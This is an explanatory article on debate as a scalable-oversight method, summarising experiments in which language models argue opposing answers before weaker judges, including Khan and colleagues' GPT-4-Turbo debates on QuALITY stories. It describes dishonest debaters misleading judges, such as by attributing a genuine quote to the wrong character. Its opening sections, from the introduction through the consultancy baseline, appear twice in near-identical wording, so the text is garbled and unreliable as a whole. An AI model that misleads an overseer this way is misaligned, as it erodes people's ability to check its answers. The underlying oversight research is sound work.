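# Debate between language models with weaker judges: the experiments of 2024

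## How debate and consultancy are tested on a weaker judge

Debate is an AI safety method for supervising a model that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. Two copies of the model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one of the answers. The idea dates from 2018, when language models could not yet argue well enough to use it, and the first large tests with them came in 2024. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo in debates about stories that the judge had not read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, widened the test to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, and a group at New York University trained models to win debates.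 All of them measured judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Judges mostly did better after a debate than after hearing a single advocate. It is harder to establish whether they did better than they would have with no help, and much of this literature addresses that question.

These experiments address the problem of scalable oversight. Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that score well. This works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they could not have found the answers themselves and cannot check them, they give high scores to whatever sounds right. To keep the human scores accurate, a scalable oversight method uses the models'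 growing ability.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise when others, such as a robot's backflip, are done well without being able to perform them. In a third group, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to spot, and for these they proposed a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

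In one example of debate, Alice and Bob argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, without fully comparing the two places. If both argue well, the outcome of that line is also evidence about the lines they did not have time to pursue.

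The case for debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent, and training a model to win debates should push it towards telling the truth. They treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting, and they give reasons to doubt it. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion. A dispute over a technical proof may also depend on a step whose terms the judge doesn't understand.

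The case for optimism is partly mathematical. Suppose Alice claims that there are a certain number of primes below 2^n, where n is too large for any judge to count them. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts is false too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half, and after about n rounds they disagree over a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect play, debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who can only check one proposed answer can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since it assumes debaters of unlimited power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and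 Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later addressed part of that assumption. The honest debater in the original framework might need an exponential number of computing steps to make its case, so they designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

The 2018 paper also contains a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then chose three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, or to 74.4% when the lying debater did not have to commit to one false digit. The debaters knew more than the judge but were no cleverer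 in any general sense, so the experiment substituted an advantage in knowledge for an advantage in reasoning. Many of the later tests do the same.

The later tests differ from the 2018 proposal in two ways that affect how much they can show. In the proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither has to lie, whereas most experimenters assign one debater the false answer. The proposal is also about training models, while Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues mainly prompt already trained models to play the roles. A high score in their tests means that a judge can tell true answers from false ones when both have an advocate. It is only indirect evidence that training on the judge's verdicts would make a model honest.

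### One debate and one consultancy

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) prints arguments that hired writers produced for two answers to a question about a science-fiction story. In the story, a machine carries off a group of humans, and the question is what the alien ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the false one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The writer defending the false answer quotes a line in which the machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged, and adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The quotation is genuine, and a judge who has not read the story has little basis for rejecting the argument. The opposing writer replies that the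 story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the machine saying that its masters only wish to question and examine the humans.

Khan and colleagues have two copies of a model debate in three fixed rounds. Both copies can read the story, but the judge cannot. In round one, each copy writes an opening argument of at most 150 words without seeing the other's. In round two, each sees the other's opening and can attack it, and in round three, each can answer the attack. A debater can quote the story to support its case. Software checks every quote against the text and marks exact matches as verified, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotes. Without this check, the debater on the false side could invent a different story. After round three, the judge reads the whole transcript and picks an answer.

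In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, is given one of the two answers and argues for it without an opponent. It can use up to 300 words, twice the debater's limit, so that the judge reads about as much as in a debate. The judge then asks a question and the consultant responds, for three rounds. The judge knows both candidate answers and that the consultant may be defending the wrong one. Khan and colleagues run the consultancy for both the correct and the false answer to each question and average the results.

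Two further conditions give these scores a scale. In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two answers and nothing else. In the full-text baseline, the judge reads the story before answering. A useful protocol should fall between them, and Khan and colleagues express its position as a fraction:

gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − direct answering) / (full-text baseline − direct answering)

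If a judge scores 50% alone, 90% with the source text and 74% after a debate, the debate has recovered 24 of the 40 points between the two baselines, or 60% of the gap. A negative value means the judge would have done better without the arguments. Questions without a source text have no full-text baseline, so the only baseline is the judge's score when answering alone. Comparing debate with that score matters most for oversight, because a debate that doesn't improve the judge's accuracy has contributed nothing, even if consultancy does worse.

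### Why consultancy starts with a handicap

Researchers now usually compare debate with consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 paper whose human experiments had 507 participants, still includes consultancy as a baseline.

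## How debate and consultancy are tested on a weaker judge

Debate is an AI safety method for supervising a model that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. Two copies of the model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one of the answers. The idea dates from 2018, when language models could not yet sustain an argument, and the first large tests with them came in 2024. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argue about stories that the judge had not read. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. A group at New York University trained models to win debates. A common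 measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Judges were mostly more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single advocate. It is harder to determine whether they were more accurate than they would have been with no help, and this question is central to much of the literature.

The problem behind these experiments is called scalable oversight. Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. This works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can neither find the answers themselves nor check the model's, they give high scores to whatever sounds right. A scalable oversight method keeps human scores accurate by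 using the models' growing abilities.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For a third kind, where an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to spot, they proposed a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

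"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, without fully comparing the two places. If both play well, the outcome of that line is also evidence about the lines they did not have time to pursue.

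The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent, and training a model to win debates should push it towards telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, and they give reasons for doubt. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion, and a dispute over a technical proof may come down to a step whose terms the judge doesn't understand.

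The case for optimism about debate is partly mathematical. Suppose Alice claims a total for the number of primes below 2^n, where n is too large for any judge to count them. She must also split that total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about n rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who can only check one proposed answer is limited to problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is smaller.

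Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later relaxed part of that assumption. In the original framework, the honest debater might need an exponential number of computing steps to make its case. The paper's protocols require only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially many.

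The 2018 paper also contains one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, and with six randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then let two debaters who could see the whole image choose three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. Judge accuracy rose to 88.9%. When the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one false digit, accuracy was 74.4%. The experiment gave the debaters more information than the judge in place of greater general reasoning ability, and many of the later tests do the same.

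Those later tests differ from the 2018 proposal in two ways that affect how much they can show. In the proposed game, the agents choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie, whereas most experimenters assign one debater the false answer. The proposal also concerns training, while Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues mainly prompt already trained models to play the roles. A high score in their tests means that a judge can tell true answers from false ones when both have an advocate, but it is only indirect evidence that training on the judge's verdicts would make a model honest.

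### One debate and one consultancy

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about a science-fiction story in which a machine carries off a group of humans. The question asks for the alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the false one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. Hired writers argued for each answer. The writer defending the false answer quotes a line in which the machine says that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged, and adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The quotation is genuine, and a judge who has not read the story has little basis for rejecting the argument. The opposing writer replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters,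 and quotes the machine's assurance that its masters only wish to question and examine the humans.

Khan and colleagues run the debate in three rounds between two copies of a model. Only the debaters can read the story, not the judge. In the first round, each debater writes an opening argument of at most 150 words without seeing the other's. In the second, each sees its opponent's opening and can attack it, and in the third, each can answer the attack. Debaters can quote the story to support their case. Software marks a quote as verified if it exactly matches the text, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotes. Without this check, the debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story. After the third round, the judge reads the full transcript and picks an answer.

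In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers without an opponent. It can use up to 300 words, twice a debater's limit, so that the judge reads about as much as in a debate. Consultancy also lasts three rounds, and the judge can question the consultant between arguments. The judge sees both answers but does not know whether the consultant is defending the correct one. Khan and colleagues run the consultancy twice for each question, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once the false one, and average the results.

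Two further conditions give these scores a scale. In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two answers and nothing else. In the full-text baseline, the judge reads the story before answering. A useful protocol should fall between them, and Khan and colleagues express its position as a fraction:

gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − direct answering) / (full-text baseline − direct answering)

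If a judge scores 50% alone, 90% with the text and 74% after a debate, the debate has recovered 24 of the 40 points, or 60% of the gap. A negative percentage means the judge would have done better to ignore the arguments. Questions without a source text have no full-text baseline, so the only baseline is the judge's score when it answers directly. This baseline is the more important of the two for oversight, because a debate that doesn't improve the judge's accuracy has contributed nothing, even if consultancy does worse on the same questions.

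### Why consultancy starts with a handicap

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces a single unreliable expert who defends a falsehood half the time. Consultancy has since become the usual comparison for debate, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports human experiments with 507 participants, still uses it as a baseline. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that consultancy also resembles ordinary use, where a person questions one model about one answer.

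Consultants are right half the time and wrong half the time so that both answers are equally likely at the outset, as they are in a debate. With this split, a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores exactly 50%. If the judge instead agrees 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, the judge gets 90% of the first kind of case and 40% of the second, for an average of (90 + 40) / 2 = 65%. In general, accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the two rates of agreement, so a consultant who becomes equally more convincing on both sides does not make the judge more accurate.

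If the judge defers to the consultant, its accuracy can fall well below what it scores by answering directly. A judge that scores 80% alone but always defers to the speaker drops to 50% with a consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, the same judge has to choose between the speakers because it cannot defer to both. Debate can therefore beat consultancy by a wide margin without telling the judge anything new. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

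A real assistant would presumably be right more than half the time. If it were right on nine questions in ten, a judge that always agreed with it would score 90% without ever catching an error. Alongside standard consultancy, Kenton and colleagues test a variant from Fabien Roger called open consultancy, which is closer to this situation because the model argues for the answer it would itself give.

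### Three gaps between judge and debaters

A judge can be weaker than the debaters because it has less information or less ability, but some experiments use a judge with neither disadvantage.

When the gap is in information, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and the judge may even be the same model as the debaters. This is easy to arrange and gives a clean measurement, but the judge's ignorance is artificial because giving it the text would remove the gap. When the gap is in ability, everyone sees the same question and the judge is a less capable model, such as GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4-Turbo. This is closer to the long-run concern, since Kenton and colleagues expect future systems to surpass people in reasoning and factual knowledge as well as in access to documents. There is no text to quote from, so the judge has to assess the reasoning without the help of verified quotes.

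When the judge and debaters are the same model and see the same material, there is no gap in ability or information between them. Such a test can show whether arguing helps a model improve its own answers. It provides little evidence about supervising a stronger model, so a null result should not count heavily against debate as an oversight method.

To test debate and consultancy with information hidden from the judge, most researchers have used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test the understanding of long documents. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers read each text in full, and Pang and colleagues paid them bonuses for questions that a reader could answer but a skimmer could not. To identify these questions, they gave five people 45 seconds per question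 to search the text and answer. A question went into the HARD subset if most of the five got it wrong while readers without a time limit got it right. About half of the questions qualified. In a separate check, the majority vote of readers without a time limit was correct on 89.1% of the HARD questions.

Most of the texts are fiction from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction. These stories suit the hidden-information design because general knowledge is of little use for questions about invented events, and because the stories are far too long for debaters to quote in full. Under the limits that Michael and colleagues set, debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. The stories are in the public domain, so a model may have seen them in training. Direct answering checks for this by having the judge answer without the text. The model judges of Khan and colleagues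 scored 48% this way, no better than guessing.

The difficulty also depends on which wrong answer is used. Each QuALITY question has four options, which debate studies reduce to two. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues keep the wrong option that readers had found most tempting, while Kenton and colleagues pick one at random, which probably makes the choice easier.

### The first trials, with people as debaters

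The earliest results on QuALITY were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. They gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds per question, showing some only the story, some the story with the excerpts, and others the arguments as well. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The excerpts therefore helped, but adding the arguments did not. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments.

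One explanation was that each writer had argued without seeing the other side, so false arguments went unrefuted. The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments, kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Under the milder of two penalties for wrong answers, judges were correct 74.8% of the time with the excerpts alone and 72.2% after reading arguments and counter-arguments. The remaining judgments were errors or abstentions. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

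Michael and colleagues changed the set-up more thoroughly. Their judges could not see the story. Both the judges and the debaters were people, and most of the debaters came from New York University's competitive debate team. The judge could question the debaters and decide after each round whether to continue. The scoring rule encouraged judges to report their uncertainty honestly. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round, so a judge who gave 50% without any extra rounds would score −1.

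| Debaters or consultant | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

With human debaters, debate led consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04) and took fewer rounds (an average of 2.7, against 4.0). Human debate averaged −0.89 under the scoring rule. The other three conditions all scored below −1, so by this measure only human debate was worth the judge's time.

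The result contradicts the earlier ones less directly than it seems to, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, for judges who could search the story and were already right about three times in four. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, for judges who began with almost no idea of the answer. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. All four accuracies are far above that starting point, so the arguments and quotes clearly informed the judge. The advantage of having an opponent is measured by the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy, and the evidence for that gap is moderate. Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the pool of participants had changed by then.

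Debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 debaters, and the consultancy results suggest this was because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers, which left an opponent little deception to expose. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 defended the false answer and only 74% of those in which it defended the true one, whereas dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor opponent. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated its engagement with the other side's arguments 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people.

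Judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy when skilled people argued instead of GPT-4. Michael and colleagues expected the same changes as models became better at arguing. The judges' errors were consistent with this prediction. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which should happen less often as debaters become more skilled. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had been unable to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which should happen more often as consultants become more skilled. However, the trend was based on only two kinds of debater, and GPT-4's scores did not differ significantly from the human ones.

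## GPT-4-Turbo debates about stories the judge cannot read

When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 argue in front of human judges, debate had no advantage over consultancy. A few months later, Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4-Turbo and found that debate had a large advantage. Their debaters planned each turn in private, and the strongest ones used only the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments. Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges, so they could repeat each condition on hundreds of questions. The paper won a best-paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

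### Questions and debaters

The questions come from the science-fiction stories in the QuALITY dataset. Khan and colleagues filtered them by stricter criteria than those for the dataset's HARD subset. They kept a question only if every reader without a time limit had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and if readers' ratings indicated that the answer required some context from the story.

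The tempting wrong answers in these questions make the judge's task harder, but they also make a real debate possible. Chat models trained with RLHF often concede when they have to defend a false answer. A concession reveals the correct answer, so it raises judge accuracy without testing whether the judge can settle a dispute. Models concede less often when the story contains quotes that seem to favour the false answer.

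To reduce concessions further, Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt, apart from the assigned answer. When they advised the debater on the false side on how to deceive, judge accuracy rose, usually because that debater admitted that its answer was wrong. They therefore chose between prompts by how often a debater won when it argued each side in turn, since conceding lowers that number. They also caution that results from models trained to be honest may not predict well how debate would work with deceptive models.

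Before each argument, the debater writes notes in a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. In the first round, the prompt asks the debater to consider what a judge who has not read the story needs to know. In the second, the debater lists the biggest flaws in the opponent's case, and in the third, it prepares answers to the opponent's criticisms. It also selects quotes in every round. Without these instructions, debaters often repeated their own points and did not answer their opponent's.

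The strongest debaters also use best-of-16 selection. GPT-4-Turbo writes 16 versions of an argument. Another copy of the model, which has not seen the story, reads each version alongside a stock reply in which the opponent only asserts that its answer is better. This copy estimates how likely the defended answer is to be correct, and the version with the highest estimate enters the debate. Consultants' arguments go through the same selection. The procedure doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. But the main judge is also GPT-4-Turbo, so the selected arguments suit that judge's preferences in particular.

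### Accuracy and the gap recovered

Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% when answering directly. With the full text, the judge scored 92.5%. Debate's share of the gap between the two baselines is therefore:

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 ≈ 62%

The same calculation gives consultancy about 13%. Khan and colleagues put debate's share at about 60%, and the small difference probably comes from mixing two sets of questions. They tested model judges on the 47 questions that they also gave to people, and on a larger set of 400. The 48% and 54% appear beside the human scores, so they seem to belong to the 47 questions. The 75.6% and 92.5% fit the larger set. If the judge reads everything twice, 400 questions produce 800 verdicts, of which 605 correct would give 75.6% and 740 would give 92.5%. The 47 questions would produce 94 verdicts,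 and no whole number of correct ones gives either percentage. Khan and colleagues calculated their 60% on the 400 questions, where a direct-answering score of about 50% would account for it.

On 47 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so consultancy's six-point lead over direct answering could be chance. Debate's lead over consultancy is larger, at 22 points, and it also held on the 400 questions with each of the four judges that Khan and colleagues tried: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral.

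More capable judges were more accurate after debates but hardly more accurate after consultancies, so consultancy recovered a smaller share of the gap as judges improved. A plausible reason is that a better judge is better at comparing two cases but cannot see what a lone consultant has left out.

Differences between the prompts may have shifted these scores. The consultant's prompt, unlike the standard debater's, includes a reminder that the main objective is winning, "not absolute honesty". Consultants on the false side may therefore have been more willing to mislead than debaters were, which would have widened debate's lead. The full-text judge also had to answer at once, while the other judges reasoned step by step first. Had it reasoned first too, it might have scored above 92.5%, and debate would have closed a smaller share of the gap.

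In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the published code on 40 questions as a course project, for about $60. Fleming again used GPT-4-Turbo for every role, but did not select among candidate arguments.

| Condition | Khan and colleagues | Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 48% | 40% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 65% |
| Debate | 76% | 82.5% |
| Full-text baseline | 92.5% | 85% |

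The consultancy score in the table is 65%, which corrects the 57.5% average that Fleming gives. The judge was right in 39 of 40 consultancies when the consultant defended the correct answer and in 13 of 40 when it defended the false one, or 52 of 80 overall.

By these scores debate recovers 94% of the gap, but that figure is too imprecise to take literally. The standard errors are about six points for debate and eight for direct answering, and the direct-answering score is below the 50% expected from guessing, which makes the gain look larger than it is. The result still suggests that debate can help on these stories without best-of-16 selection. Because Fleming used the same code and dataset as the original experiment, any flaw in the original design would also affect this result.

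### The contribution of quotes and rounds

Khan and colleagues ran both protocols in three versions to find out what the judge was relying on. The debaters or consultant could present only quotes from the story, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotes helped the false side more than the true one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read and they are closer to how people use language models.

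This agrees with the first study by Parrish and colleagues, in which excerpts from the story helped human readers and written arguments added nothing. It suggests that much of debate's gain over direct answering comes from letting the judge read genuine passages. The opponent may still be important, because even when the debaters only quote, each side looks for passages that favour its answer, so the judge sees evidence that a lone consultant would leave out. The experiment can't measure that effect because it has no condition in which a neutral model picks the quotes.

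When Khan and colleagues ran both protocols for up to six rounds on the 400 questions, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. A one-round debate contains no rebuttals, so the exchange that Irving and colleagues expected to expose false claims seems to have added little for these judges once they had read two opposing openings.

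Khan and colleagues infer that the false side becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on, and suggest that debaters on the true side need to find better quotes. But in later rounds, the model that selected arguments gave lower probabilities to the false side's arguments and higher ones to the true side's, which suggests the opposite trend. They chose three rounds, the fewest that allow both criticism and a reply.

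Judges in consultancy became more accurate with more rounds. Consultants became less convincing whether they argued for the right or the wrong answer, so the drop must have been larger for those arguing for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4-Turbo's questions to the consultant made the judge less inclined to agree. At three rounds, debate is slightly past its peak accuracy and consultancy has not yet reached its own, so debate's lead would probably be smaller in a longer test.

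In debate, by contrast, every model judge became less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters between rounds. The debaters' prompt in this version also contained the reminder about winning, so the questions may not be the only cause. Fleming also saw accuracy fall, from 82.5% to 75%, but the difference is only three correct answers.

### Biases of the model judges

Model judges preferred longer arguments. Khan and colleagues suspected this when debaters revised their arguments in response to criticism. The revisions won more often, but they were also longer, so it was unclear whether they were better. To check, they had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debate with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the judge favoured the longer arguments. They then imposed strict limits. Debaters aimed for 100 words, and the software rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150. Consultants aimed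 for 200 words, with a range of 140 to 300. If too few arguments qualified, the software truncated the overlong ones.

The order of the answers also affected verdicts, most of all with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues had the judge read every transcript twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. They kept answer letters and opponents' names out of the standard debaters' prompts so that they could reverse a transcript without generating a new debate. Averaging does not make the judge less biased, but it keeps the bias from raising the judge's score, since a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%.

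Judges also believed what they read too readily, including quotes that the software had marked as unverified. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by editing finished transcripts and having the model judge them again. In each edit, they removed the marks from one debater's quotes or changed them from verified to unverified. With an early version of the judge's prompt, accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they edited, so the judge was ignoring the marks. They then rewrote the prompt to explain the marks and tell the judge to base its trust on verified quotes. After that, accuracy was high when the false side's quotes had lost their verification and low when the true side's had. The judge was now using the marks, but they didn't stop it from trusting a consultant who quoted selectively.

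GPT-4-Turbo gave its verdicts higher probabilities than its accuracy justified, and Khan and colleagues found no remedy for this overconfidence. It sometimes reversed a verdict because the answers had changed places and was still more than 98% confident. If a judge's confidence were reliable, a supervisor could discard the uncertain verdicts and the rest would be very accurate. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence cut-off, but even the most confident verdicts were not highly accurate, especially in consultancy. Khan and colleagues expected better-calibrated probabilities from the GPT-4 base model, the version without chat training, but it always chose the first answer. Overconfidence doesn't affect the accuracy scores, which count only the answer the judge picks.

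### Making the judge more accurate

Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in debate without changing the debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times, with some randomness in its output, and taking the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy by four points and removed 19% of the errors, and more votes did not help further. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Voting cancels mistakes that vary between readings, but a judge misled by a consultant probably makes the same mistake every time.

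Worked examples had a similar effect on GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues added human debates from Michael and colleagues' experiments to the judge's prompt, each followed by the correct answer. Up to four examples raised accuracy by as much as six points, and more than four didn't raise it further. Debates that human judges had got wrong helped no more than randomly chosen ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse with more examples.

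Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues used 569 samples from the same human debates. When they trained the model to output only the letter of the correct answer, it became as accurate as Claude 2.1 was without examples. When they trained it to write out the human judges' reasoning as well, its accuracy fell. They believe imitating people's reasoning kept the model from learning to weigh the arguments effectively.

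Majority voting has an advantage for oversight because it doesn't require correct answers. Worked examples and fine-tuning both require questions that someone has already answered reliably. A supervisor could take these from easier material, but the judge's improvement would then have to carry over to questions that people cannot answer. These experiments provide little evidence about whether it would, since the human debates were also about QuALITY stories.

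### What a verified quote cannot settle

The quote check ignores punctuation and capital letters, and it cannot show who speaks the words, when, or in reply to what. Debaters on the false side can exploit this, and they did in two of the debates that Khan and colleagues print, both with human judges.

In one question, the correct answer is that a girl called Teena joins her friend Eddie on a hike to look for uranium, and the false answer is that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The debater arguing for the false answer quoted real passages in which Eddie explains how isotopes are made. Its opponent replied that this conversation takes place later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

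In the other debate, the question is what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are both visitors from other planets. Paul is looking for a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater arguing for the false answer quotes the narrator's description of his job and attributes it to Paul. Its opponent correctly objects that these are the narrator's words, but repeats the same quote about meat in all three rounds and never quotes the surrounding dialogue, which would have shown who was speaking. The judge picks the false answer with 55% confidence.

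Khan and colleagues regard their results as limited to debates with verifiable evidence, since a debater without verified quotes could invent a story. They expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. A debate about a scientific question might also need far more material than one short story, and a model may know things that it cannot trace to any source. Debate mostly failed to help in the team's early trials on questions with no hidden text.

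## Whether more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate

The 76% accuracy of model judges after debates was measured with only one strong debater model, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection. To help people supervise future models, debate has to keep working as those models get better at arguing. Khan and colleagues therefore built 20 debaters of different strengths, ranked them by how often they persuaded the judge, and measured the judge's accuracy with each. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

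### Measuring persuasiveness

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure a judge's accuracy, but scalable oversight is meant for questions that nobody can yet answer. Developers could still train a model to be persuasive on those questions, because persuasiveness depends only on which answer the judge picks. Whether they should depends on whether more persuasive debaters also make the judge more accurate, which researchers can test on questions with known answers.

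The basic measure is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues ran every match twice, swapping the debaters' answers the second time, and averaged the results:

win rate of A against B = (share A wins with the first assignment + share A wins after the swap) / 2

A is more persuasive than B if this figure is above 50%. Win rates against different opponents are not comparable, since a weak debater is easier to beat than a strong one. Elo ratings, which chess players use, solve this by placing all debaters on one scale. The difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

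expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimised the squared differences between expected and observed win rates, with unaided Claude 2.1 fixed at zero. Across all their model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60. The difference is 201 points, so the expected win rate for GPT-4-Turbo is:

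1 / (1 + 10^(−201/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.314) ≈ 76%

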